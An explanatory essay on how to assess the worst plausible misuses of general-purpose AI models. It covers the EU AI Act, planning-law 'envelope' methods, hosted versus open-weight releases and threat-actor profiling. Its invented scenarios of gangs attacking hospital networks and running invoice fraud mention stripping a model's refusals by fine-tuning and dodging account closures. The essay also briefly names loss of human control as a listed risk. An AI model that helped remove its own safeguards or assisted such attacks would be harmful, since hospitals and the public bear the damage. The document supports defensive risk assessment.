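# Assessing the worst misuses of a general-purpose AI model when its uses are not specified

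## Why a model without a stated use is hard to assess

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and its developer releases it without one fixed application. The large language models behind chat assistants are the familiar example. When developers, regulators and outside researchers assess the risks of such a model, part of their work is to identify how somebody could misuse it to cause harm. The usual methods of risk assessment are poorly suited to this because they start from a description of what the product is for.

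Suppose a developer offers one model to a public hospital, a bank and the general public. The hospital wants it to sort emergency patients by urgency, the bank wants it to score loan applicants, and the public will use it as a chat assistant for any purpose they choose. Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the hospital and the bank would each have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Article 27, in the European Commission's online text, places that duty on public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy a "high-risk" system (the Act's label for systems with certain sensitive uses), and on some financial firms. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment*, explains that these financial firms are those that use such systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

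An assessor who tried to fill in the main items for all three customers would get roughly this:

| Item in Article 27 | Hospital | Bank | Public chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process in which the organisation will use the system | Sorting emergency patients | Scoring loan applications | Nobody has named one |
| Period and frequency of use | Every arrival, day and night | Every application | Unknown |
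| People whom the use is likely to affect | Patients | Applicants and their households | Potentially anyone |
| Specific risks of harm to those people | Late treatment | Unfair refusal of credit | No basis for an answer |

The model is the same in all three columns, but the last cannot be filled in, even with more effort, until somebody names a use. The standard assessment starts with the process in which the model will be used. The people at risk depend on that process, the specific harms depend on the people, and the remaining items (human oversight, and what to do if the harm occurs) depend on both. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the whole assessment to the "specific context of use".

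### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Two definitions in Article 3 of the Act matter most here. The *intended purpose* of an AI system is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, broadly, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is a use outside the intended purpose that may still result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Engineers of self-driving cars use a similar but narrower concept, the operational design domain, which is the specific conditions under which a system should work properly.

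Risk management for high-risk systems depends on these two definitions. Under Article 9, the provider identifies the risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose, estimates them for that purpose and for foreseeable misuse, and tests the system against metrics and probability thresholds that suit the purpose. Article 3 even defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose.

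Misuse in this sense need not involve malice. A loan officer who runs job applicants through the bank's credit model is misusing it, and a provider could have foreseen this. Under Recital 65, providers should look for uses that follow from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics and use of a particular system. This is workable for a credit model, but it gives the provider of a chat assistant open to everybody very little to predict from, because almost any behaviour can be expected from at least one user.

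If a provider does not state a system's purpose, a regulator can infer one. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and the guidelines are not binding. The high-risk duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027.

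A customer can also change a system's purpose. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (CEE Legal Matters) gives the hypothetical case of a company whose staff use Microsoft's assistant Copilot to screen CVs, although Microsoft's policy forbids it. This would change the system's intended purpose for that company, and the company could become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing.

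Both rules help to settle who owes which legal duty, but they are little help to an assessor worried about deliberate harm. The inferred purposes come from a list of sensitive but mostly lawful activities, such as lending, and sales material does not mention people planning attacks.

### Why the Act has separate duties for models

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the gap to a European Commission white paper of February 2020, which judged the risk of an AI application by its sector and intended use. GPT-3, which was then one of the best language models and had no intended purpose, came out in June 2020, but the Commission's proposal of April 2021 kept the same approach. A compromise text from the presidency of the EU Council mentioned general-purpose AI systems later in 2021, but European policymakers saw how large the gap was only after ChatGPT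 was released in November 2022. They then added further provisions, when the legislation was already well advanced. Boine and Rolnick, writing about the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, compare the result to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

The final law addresses this problem by regulating AI systems and models separately. A *system* is what people use, such as the bank's scoring tool, and a *model* is a component inside it. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the model's ultimate use. Regulating models separately also has a practical purpose, since one model may be part of many products and, as Recital 101 notes, the companies that build those products need to understand the model to meet their own obligations. Article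 53 therefore requires model providers to document training, testing and evaluation results, and to tell those companies what the model can and cannot do. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, whose providers have heavier duties. A model can fall into this category because of the computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or because the Commission designates it. Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to evaluate them, test them adversarially (try to make them do harm), and assess and mitigate systemic risks.

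Recital 110 is the closest thing in the Act to guidance on what such an assessment should examine. It names intentional misuse, including lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons and help with offensive hacking. It also lists factors that affect systemic risk: the model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools, how the developer releases it, and whether someone can remove its guardrails. An assessor can establish most of these without knowing any customer's purpose, but the Act provides no method for turning them into a finding.

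### Hazard, harm, risk, misuse and capability

*Harm* is the injury or loss itself, such as a death or a hospital that cannot treat patients. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Article 3 of the Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A mild harm that happens constantly can therefore carry a larger risk than a severe harm that is unlikely.

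*Capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions. For example, a model might be able to find security flaws in software. A hospital's technicians could use that capability to repair their network. It becomes a hazard when people who want to break into the network also have access to it. The size of the risk then depends on how many of them there are, how competent they are, and how well the hospital has defended itself. A test of the model alone measures the capability but none of these other factors, so its result is not a measure of the risk.

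In the assessment of general-purpose models, *misuse* usually means deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. That is narrower than the Act's foreseeable misuse, which includes carelessness such as the loan officer's. It is also narrower than the usage in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), which borrows the term "misuse case" from software security and applies it to accidents as well as attacks. The broader usage is sensible, since one safeguard can often stop both. But the difference matters for a worst-case assessment, because people who intend harm can spend money on an attack and try again after the model refuses.

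### Four kinds of case

"Worst case" is ambiguous, and people who argue about the dangers of a model are often arguing about different cases. One example is an attack on hospitals by someone who uses the model to find flaws in hospital software.

The *worst imaginable* case is the most harmful outcome anyone can describe, such as one person using the model to shut down every hospital in the country for months. Only imagination limits such a case. An assessor could describe one for almost any model, so it cannot be used to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

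The *worst plausible* case is the most harmful outcome that a credible actor could reach within stated assumptions. For example, if the assumptions allow an extortion gang with some experience, several months and paid access to the model, the assessor might conclude that the gang could close the emergency departments of a ten-hospital group for ten days, which is 100 hospital-days of closure. The figure depends on the assumptions. It may rise if the gang can download the model and remove its safeguards, and it should fall if the gang has only a weekend.

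The *expected* case is an average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given year there is a 90 per cent chance of no closure, a 9 per cent chance of a small attack that costs 2 hospital-days, and a 1 per cent chance of the 100-day attack. The expected harm is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.18 hospital-days a year.

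No single year would produce the average harm of 1.18. The rare attack contributes 1.00 of that figure, so the average depends almost entirely on the probability that the assessor knows least about. If that probability were two per cent instead of one, with the extra percentage point taken from the years with no attack, the expected harm would nearly double.

The *observed* case is what has happened and been noticed. For example, one hospital might have lost two days, and investigators might then have found traces of the model in the attackers' work. Before release, there are no observations of the model in public use. In the invented example, no attack would be observed in nine years out of ten after release either, even though the worst plausible case was 100 hospital-days throughout. A clean record is weak evidence about rare attacks, and it omits any attack in which nobody detected the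 model's role.

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the worst plausible case, particularly if the decision is hard to reverse. An insurer would mostly want the expected case, and an incident investigator works from the observed one. Describing the worst plausible case specifies the outcome whose probability still has to be estimated.

### Wait, assess each use, or assess what the model could enable

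An assessor with a model and no stated use can respond in three ways.

A developer who waits until somebody names a use has concrete evidence to assess and does not have to answer for far-fetched scenarios. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can also tighten safeguards or cut off a customer when trouble appears. Waiting works much less well for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can neither control nor recall the copies. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that risk measures may be harder to apply after an open-source release, so providers of models with systemic risk may need to apply them beforehand. Waiting is also a poor way to learn about criminal uses, because criminals do not disclose them.

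The Act requires the hospital and the bank to assess each use separately, which is the only adequate way to assess the risks to their patients and applicants. The hospital's assessment covers patients and the bank's covers borrowers, but neither covers a stranger who uses the public chat assistant to prepare an attack on the hospital. Separate assessments can also miss a weakness that the uses share. Barrett and colleagues warn of "correlated robustness failures", where one fault in a widely used model shows up in several critical sectors at once.

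The remaining response is to assess what the model could enable, within stated assumptions about who might misuse it, what access they have, and what they may change. These assumptions form an envelope, a term already used in planning law, where a developer can seek consent for a project within stated limits before the design is final.

Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue for looking for misuse early. They wrote their guidance to supplement the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to help assessors examine an underlying AI system without being certain of every product that people might build on it. They argue that developers can reduce a risk more easily and cheaply if they find it early in the system's life than if they wait "until specific intended use cases are marketed or deployed". They therefore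 recommend looking for misuse cases at every major stage from planning to retirement, and again at least once a year. For large models, they add a further search after training, since such models can turn out to have abilities that nobody planned.

They also respond to the objection that this would create extra work. Most AI systems, they argue, are either narrow products or applications built on somebody else's model, so the work would fall mainly on the few developers of large general-purpose platforms. Companies building on those platforms could then use the developers' findings.

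Barrett and colleagues make a good case for assessing a model early, but a weaker one for how much an early assessment will find. Their main precedent is OpenAI, which listed categories of possible misuse when it announced GPT-2 in 2019 and later disallowed certain uses of GPT-3, but they say only that the list "apparently informed" the later rules. They also concede that emergent hazardous abilities may be difficult or impossible to detect in more advanced systems, so an early assessment can miss things. It can also lead readers to overestimate the risk if they take a conditional finding ("a gang with these resources could do this") for a forecast. The hospital and the bank still have to assess their own uses, but the early work gives them and the public some knowledge, before a hostile user has the model, of what that user could do with it.

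In practice the assessment runs as follows:

1. Set the assumptions about actors, access, modification, tools and resources.
2. List the possible misuses and choose which to test.
3. Find out how capable a misuser could make the model, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training.
4. Test the model on proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the steps of a real misuse.
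5. Measure uplift, the improvement in what people can achieve with the model over what they achieve without it.
6. Estimate the harm that could follow.
7. Decide whether to release the model, in what form, and with which safeguards.

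## Setting the assumptions

In planning law, a "Rochdale envelope" is a way to assess a building project before its design is final. An English judge worked out the method in two cases about a business park in Rochdale. The comparison with AI models is only an analogy, but the cases show what goes wrong when an authority assesses one thing and permits another.

### The Rochdale cases

In February 1998 two developers applied to build Kingsway Business Park on a 213-hectare site beside the M62 motorway. They expected the work to take about 15 years and could not know which companies would want buildings there. So they made a "bare outline" application, which asked for permission in principle and left every detail for later approval. However, regulations based on a European directive first required an environmental assessment that described the design and the size or scale of the development.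 For this, the developers' consultants used an illustrative masterplan with about 357,000 square metres of floor space on 114 hectares.

The council granted permission that August without holding the developers to the masterplan. One condition stated that the permission did not approve the masterplan, and no condition limited the total floor space. Local residents challenged the permission in court, and Mr Justice Sullivan of the Queen's Bench Division quashed it in May 1999 in *R. v Rochdale M.B.C* (1999), which lawyers call *Tew*. The council had considered the effects of the development shown in the masterplan, but its permission allowed a different development whose size nobody could work out.

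The council had argued that it could deal with any problems when it approved the details. The judge disagreed, because by then the council would have accepted the development in principle and could not stop it, even if serious harm came to light. The public would also have weaker rights to comment at that stage. The judge suggested that the consultants could assess a range of possible floor areas and the council could then impose conditions to keep the development within it.

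The developers came back with a much fuller application covering 20 plots. For the largest building, a warehouse on plot T, it gave a floor area of 80,412 square metres, a height of 25 metres and 804 parking spaces, but it left the building's appearance to be decided later. The council tied the new permission to the layout and the heights because, it said, a material change to the layout might have an impact that nobody had assessed.

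One of the residents challenged this permission too, in the England and Wales High Court, and lost (*Milne, R (on the application of) v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council*, 2000). The same judge held that a project may evolve over many years if the developer defines its parameters clearly, the assessment takes account of what they allow, and conditions keep the project inside them. Detailed drawings of every building would have been "an immensely detailed work of fiction", since the eventual occupiers would want something else. He approved of a cautious worst-case approach, so that the measures to reduce harm would be adequate even then. But he did not ask the consultants to consider every conceivable outcome, such as the council approving a building in a shocking colour, which was possible in theory but not likely.

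The Planning Inspectorate, the agency that examines applications for major infrastructure in England and Wales, later turned these rulings into general guidance. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018), usually known as Advice Note Nine, covers projects such as offshore wind farms, whose developers often do not know which turbines they will buy. The method has three steps:

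1. The applicant explains what is undecided and why, and sets limits, for example on the number of turbines and the height of the blade tips.
2. The applicant works out which of the permitted values would do the most harm, and assesses the project on that basis.
3. The consent forbids anything outside the limits.

The wording may soon change. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2026), an update to its advice on cumulative effects, announced a review of the whole collection to bring it into line with the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025.

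### The parameters for a model

An assessor needs parameters that describe what a misuser has and can do. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists several but gives no values. The following eight cover most of what matters.

*Skill and money.* The assessor might assume the attacker is a lone person with no training and a few hundred dollars, a criminal group with some experience and a budget, or a state agency. It is best to set skill and money separately, because a rich group with no expertise can rent computers at once but needs time to find and hire people who know how to use them. Profiles of particular kinds of attacker help with this choice and also affect which misuses are worth testing.

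The assessor should state what form of access users have. Some have only a chat window, while others have a programming interface that lets their own software send the model thousands of requests. Users of an open-weight model have a copy of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The assessor should also say whether they assume a hosted model's weights will stay secret, because a thief who copied them would have the same access as a user of an open-weight model.

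*Modification.* A chat user can change only the instructions. A developer may also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on examples they supply. The developer can screen those examples. People who have the model's weights can carry out any further training they can pay for.

Tools are other programs that the model can operate, such as a web browser or software that runs the code it writes. They may let the model carry out some of the steps of a misuse itself, rather than only give advice. Users often supply the tools, so a model may have some that aren't listed on the developer's product page. A misuser may also combine several models, so other companies' models also count as tools.

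The chance that a misuse succeeds depends partly on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at some step in 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. The formula overstates the chance if attempts keep failing for the same reason. The assessor also has to consider the consequences of a failure. A gang can throw away a faulty program and ask for another, but a failed break-in may alert the target.

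*Scale of use* is how much the misuser does at the same time, such as the number of hospitals a gang attacks in one week. It differs from the number of attempts, since a gang could make a thousand attempts at a single hospital.

*State of safeguards.* Safeguards include the model's refusals, filters on its inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. The assessor can assume that they work as designed, work only as well as they do against a determined attacker, or are absent. Whether they are good enough to justify a release is a later question.

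The period an assessment covers matters because computing gets cheaper over time and misusers learn from one another. An assessment of a hosted model can cover the time until the next planned review, but copies of an open-weight model can remain in use indefinitely.

Under Advice Note Nine, applicants should make every effort to settle details before they apply, and should justify any flexibility they still want. An assessor can usefully apply the same rule to all eight by asking the developer what it has already decided. If the developer has firmly ruled out fine-tuning by customers, for example, the assessor has no reason to leave that open.

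### One model released in two ways

Consider again the extortion gang that wants to close hospitals' emergency departments. Suppose a developer has finished training a model but has not decided whether to host it or publish its weights. The assessor could write down two sets of assumptions, with invented figures:

| Parameter | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and money | Five people with some hacking experience and $50,000 | The same gang |
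| Form of access | Paid accounts on the programming interface; the developer can see requests | A downloaded copy on rented computers; the developer sees nothing |
| Modification | Instructions, plus any fine-tuning that passes the developer's screening | Any further training that $50,000 will buy, including training to remove refusals |
| Tools | The gang's own software, connected through the interface | The same software, connected directly |
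| Number of attempts | As many as the gang can make before the developer closes its accounts, including replacement accounts | As many as the budget allows |
| Scale of use | Limited by the developer's usage caps and by the risk of detection | Limited by the cost of computing and the gang's own time |
| State of safeguards | As effective as they prove against a determined attacker | Absent |
| Period covered | Six months, until the next review | Three years, with a check each year on prices and tools |

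The gang is the same in both columns so that any difference in the result comes from the release. A fuller assessment would add people who matter only when the weights are public, such as a group that would never use a service that keeps records.

Most of the other differences follow from the form of access. Once the gang has its own copy, the developer cannot screen its training data, cap its usage or close its account. The assessor therefore cannot set each row independently. An open-weight release with working account suspensions is impossible, so even a cautious assessor has no reason to assess it. Lucy Whitter, an environmental scientist at the consultancy Peter Brett Associates, gives similar advice to planners. She thinks assessors should consider every version of a scheme that the parameters allow, and should write the parameters to rule out impossible versions.

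Keeping two envelopes is also better than merging them. Whitter warns against parameters so wide that they "effectively represent more than one scheme". If one envelope covered both kinds of release, its worst case would almost certainly come from the open-weight column, so the developer would learn very little about the hosted service, which might be the only product it offers.

### Envelopes that are too wide or too narrow

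The easiest mistake for a cautious assessor is to allow any actor, any budget, any modification and unlimited time. The assessment then covers the worst imaginable case instead of the worst plausible one. A state agency with a billion dollars and ten years could train its own model, so the developer learns almost nothing about this model from a finding that such an agency could do terrible things with it.

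In the planning case *Milne*, the judge said that the need for flexibility did not excuse developers from describing their projects adequately, and that an authority faced with unnecessary flexibility could demand more detail or refuse consent. The Planning Inspectorate also tells applicants to consider whether they can robustly assess a project's effects when many parameters are undecided. A simple check for an AI model is to apply the same envelope to a much weaker model from several years ago. If the finding is the same, it comes entirely from the assumptions about the actor.

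The assumptions can also be so narrow that they rule out the misuse being assessed. Suppose an assessor assumes that users will follow the terms of service, that the model will refuse harmful requests and that nobody will fine-tune it. If a gang asks for help, the model is assumed to refuse, and the assessor records no harm. This shows only that the model is safe if its safeguards work, but whether they work was a large part of what the assessor needed to find out.

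Assessing the masterplan in *Tew* was a similar mistake. The plan showed one way of building the park, and Whitter points out that an assessment of such a plan can under-report the effects if the developer builds something else. An assessor of an AI model makes the same mistake by testing only the chat product that the developer has in mind when the developer also sells access to the bare model.

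The planning cases can mislead on this point. The judge in *Milne* allowed assessors to rely on other controls, such as pollution law, and to assume that the responsible authorities would operate them with reasonable competence. That is fair for a business park, because its builders have no particular wish to defeat the pollution inspectors. But a misuser wants to defeat the safeguards and will look for the request or account that gets past them. For the same reason, an assessor cannot set aside a strange route to harm the way the judge set aside the strangely coloured building. Unlike a council, which has no motive to approve the worst building, a gang will choose the worst route it can find.

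A subtler mistake that makes an envelope too narrow is to rely on how the developer behaves today. The offshore wind industry has had a long dispute about this. The Crown Estate's *Headroom in Cumulative Offshore Windfarm Impacts for Seabirds* (2021) explains that companies often build fewer turbines than their consents allow, and would like later assessments to use the smaller numbers. Regulators in England advised that the built design had to be "legally secured" first, since otherwise the consent might still permit the larger one. The same standard suits an AI model. A developer may not offer fine-tuning now, but the assessor should count on that only if the developer has committed to a new assessment before offering it.

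An assessor can avoid both errors by running the assessment with more than one value for the uncertain parameter. For the hosted service, the assessor could estimate the worst case twice, once with safeguards as they perform under attack and once without safeguards. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the worst case depends on the safeguards.

### Why the worst case may not be at every maximum

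Setting every parameter to its most dangerous value finds the worst case if the parameters are independent and each makes things worse as it rises, but often they are not independent. Some planning guidance still seems to recommend this method. Designing Buildings' *Rochdale Envelope* quotes a 2018 Scottish handbook that describes an assessment "based on the maximum extents of the parameters". An offshore wind farm in the United States shows the size of the error this method can cause.

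BOEM's *Project Design Envelope and Maximum-Case Scenario* sets out the parameters for the SouthCoast Wind project. (BOEM is the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the federal regulator.) The developer may install up to 147 turbines on several types of foundation. The largest type takes up 4.90 acres of seabed, so the maximum of each parameter gives 147 × 4.90, or about 720 acres. But the developer may use that type for no more than 85 turbines. The next largest type takes up 2.61 acres, so the real maximum is

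85 × 4.90 + 62 × 2.61 = 578 acres.

The simple method overstates the damage by about a quarter, and it describes a wind farm that the developer may not build.

For a model, the dangerous value of one parameter can depend on another in a less obvious way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gang uses the hosted service to attack several hospitals at once. Each hospital brings an independent 10 per cent chance that the developer notices and stops the whole operation before it does any damage. If the gang attacks *n* hospitals, it can expect to hit *n* × 0.9ⁿ of them. With an open-weight copy, the developer notices nothing, but the hospitals or the police might still notice and stop the operation, so the assumed chance is 2 per cent per hospital. The envelope allows up to 40 targets.

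| Hospitals attacked at once | Expected number hit, hosted service | Expected number hit, open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 13.4 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 17.8 |

On the hosted service the gang does best with about ten targets, and an assessor who looked only at the maximum of 40 would conclude that it could achieve almost nothing. With open weights the gang does best at the maximum. A gang that attacks 40 hospitals through the hosted service still has a 1.5 per cent chance of hitting them all. Whether this counts as the worst plausible case depends on how unlikely a plausible outcome can be. That cut-off is an assumption that is easy to leave out, and the assessor has to choose it and state it.

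The same can be true of skill. A very skilled group can do more damage in total but may need the model less, so the model may *add* the most harm when a moderately skilled group uses it.

Different harms also have different worst cases. BOEM identifies a maximum case for each affected resource, because the height of the turbine blades matters to birds while the area of the foundations matters to animals on the seabed. For a model, the worst case for mass fraud probably depends most on scale, while the worst case for a break-in at one well-defended hospital probably depends most on skill and the number of attempts. The assessor should look for the worst combination of these factors separately for each misuse.

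Adding up the results can overestimate or underestimate the total harm. The Crown Estate notes that adding the worst case of every wind farm may overestimate seabird deaths, since few farms reach their assessed maximum. Adding the worst cases of several misuses would likewise assume that the same gang could spend its full $50,000 on each. On the other hand, Advice Note Nine asks applicants to look for effects that are minor separately but significant together, and a model's modest skill at writing deceptive emails may matter much more to a gang that can also use the model to find software flaws.

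### Assumptions that nobody can enforce

The analogy with planning is weakest at its last step. The conditions on the second Rochdale permission turned the consultants' assumptions into legal limits. A developer who built a 30-metre warehouse on plot T would have broken a condition, and the council could have acted.

The developer of a hosted model can enforce several of the limits in the hosted column. It can cap usage, decline to offer fine-tuning, close accounts, and promise a new assessment before it adds tools or a new form of access. It cannot control how skilled or rich its users are, and it can act only against abuse that it detects.

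Nobody maintains the limits in the open-weight column. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer cannot enforce it on people it cannot see. Planning conditions can have the same problem. In *Tew*, the Queen's Bench Division heard about a 1979 Scottish case in which the government had allowed improvements to an airport on conditions meant to control the direction of take-offs and landings. The airport's owner had no power over this, because the Civil Aviation Authority decided it. The Scottish court held that the conditions were "quite incapable of enforcement", but the Rochdale conditions survived a similar challenge. An assumption that people who download a model will leave its refusals in place is much like the airport conditions, except that no equivalent authority exists for the developer to persuade.

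This changes what the figures in the open-weight column mean. The "$50,000" in the table is an estimate of what a credible gang would spend, not an instruction like "no higher than 25 metres" in a planning permission, and it may be wrong. The assessor should therefore base each value on what misusers could do, regardless of what a licence allows, and give evidence for it, such as the price of renting computers or what similar gangs have spent. Where there is little evidence, choosing a generous value matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because the developer cannot correct a mistake later. The council in *Tew* would likewise have been unable to correct a mistake once it had accepted the business park in principle.

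Even if nobody can enforce an envelope, stating it shows readers what the finding depends on, so that they can dispute an assumption or repeat the assessment when the facts change. Engineers accept a similar limit when they test AI systems at the edges of their operating conditions, though they use the word "envelope" in a different sense. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* warns that results from such tests may not carry over to situations outside the tested conditions. Assessments of misuse have the further difficulty that misusers may go outside the assumed conditions on purpose.

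## Listing the misuses and choosing which to test

Once the assumptions are fixed, the assessor knows roughly who might misuse the model but not what they would do with it. Possible misuses range from running romance scams to making nerve agents, and even a rich developer can test for only a few properly. The assessor therefore needs a long list of possible misuses and a defensible way to choose which to test.

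### Where candidates come from

Risk catalogues are the quickest place to start. The best known is probably the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). A catalogue stops the assessor from forgetting a whole category. But an entry such as "fraud, scams and manipulation" is too broad to test, and the repository omits any harm that all 74 frameworks overlooked.

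Experts can say which parts of a crime are difficult in practice. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests letting experts experiment with early versions of a model. "Dual-use foundation model" is the American term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. NIST also warns that knowledge of some dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, may be closely guarded, so a developer may have nobody to ask. The choice of experts affects the list too, since a panel of virologists, for example, will mostly suggest misuses involving viruses.

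Incident records show how people have already misused similar models. NIST recommends looking at them before training begins, and giving most weight to models that many people have used and studied. The records are good evidence that a misuse is possible, but they don't cover misuses that nobody has yet managed.

### The European procedure

The European Union has made this search a formal process. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

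Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a provider first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on sources such as incident databases, expert interviews and studies of what other models can do. It then examines each risk and keeps those that are "systemic", meaning specific to the most advanced models, significant for the EU market, and able to spread at scale through the products built on those models.

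Whatever this search turns up, the provider must add four risks that the Code names:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Loss of control is mainly about the model's own behaviour. The other three are largely misuses.

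For each risk, the provider writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about, then works out the pathways in more detail. Samwald and colleagues ask only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate", which leaves a lot to the provider. The provider's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the scenario, so a provider that describes unskilled misusers lowers the minimum standard for its own testing.

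In its glossary, the Code describes outside attackers who might try to steal a model without state backing as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place. It gives no such description of the people who might misuse a model after release.

### Writing a threat model

NIST recommends that a threat model, which it calls a threat profile, cover who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model's capabilities apply to each task, and the harm that could result. One capability may need several threat models, since a criminal gang and a government would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

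NIST does not seem to have finished this guidance. The second draft came out in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. At the end of 2025, Digital Policy Alert, a public tracker of technology rules, still listed no later step in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. The draft was based partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked the same month the draft came out.

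More recent American guidance concerns incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers AI agents that do things nobody told them to do, and its definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a part on misuse to its general incident-response guidance. That would help organisations respond to misuse, but the 2025 draft is still the only official American advice for developers on foreseeing it.

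### Breaking a misuse into steps

Another hypothetical gang has five members and $50,000, like the one that attacked hospital networks, but prefers fraud. Its members pose as a supplier and persuade hospital finance offices to pay invoices into the wrong bank account. The assessor could split this into four steps and estimate how many frauds a month the gang could get through each one. The figures are invented.

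| Step | What the gang needs | Frauds a month without the model | Frauds a month with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose hospitals and learn who supplies them | Time to search public information | 300 | 3,000 |
| Send a convincing first message | Fluent writing and some knowledge of the trade | 60 | 3,000 |
| Answer questions until the hospital pays | The same, at greater length and at short notice | 10 | 500 |
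| Receive the money and move it on | Bank accounts that do not lead back to the gang | 40 | 40 |

The gang can complete only as many frauds as its slowest step allows. Without the model, the slowest is the third step, correspondence, which limits the gang to ten frauds a month because its members write the hospitals' language badly and each correspondence takes them days. With the model, they could keep up 500 correspondences a month, fifty times as many, but they have accounts to receive only 40 payments, so their frauds increase only fourfold.

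An assessor who tested only the first step would find a tenfold improvement that makes no difference to the number of frauds. The assessor should test the third step, where a lack of skill now holds the gang back, and ask a fraud investigator whether a model could help the gang get more accounts, since the number of accounts becomes the limit once the writing is easy. The table leaves out the quality of the letters. Better letters might persuade a larger share of hospitals to pay, which would matter to a gang with spare accounts.

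NIST points out that a model usually helps with only some of the tasks in a chain. Public harms often require physical equipment, a means of distribution, or dealings with other people, and existing controls on these may affect the real risk much more than the model does. In the fraud example, the banks' checks on new customers are one such control.

Breaking a misuse into steps can also mislead, because the assessor tends to list the steps criminals follow today, and a model may let them skip a step or change the order. To catch this, the assessor could ask an expert how they would commit the crime if skilled labour were free.

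### Novices, experts and everyone else

The members of the fraud gang know a great deal about fraud and very little about AI, so neither "novice" nor "expert" fits them. Yet many developers describe misusers in roughly these terms. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of a misuser that twelve developers gave when discussing weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks in their published safety policies. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor", and OpenAI to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no misuser. Magic, a small developer, gave the most specific description, of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

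The vague labels make tests harder to design. Zhang asks, for example, whether testers should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the misuser has, which "low-skilled" doesn't specify.

Zhang's master's capstone at Tsinghua University, which appeared online in August 2026, replaces the labels with six attributes, each divided into tiers. It focuses on open-weight releases. The last column below applies the tiers to the fraud gang, although Zhang designed them for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

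| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The fraud gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into an existing product | Makes breakthroughs that surprise the field | 1 of 5 |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery and innovates | 4 of 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster does everything | An institution of 100 or more with formal records of what it has learned | 2 of 5 |
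| Operational infrastructure | Has what anybody can get | Runs large, permanent facilities | 3 of 4 |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 2 of 5 |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 |

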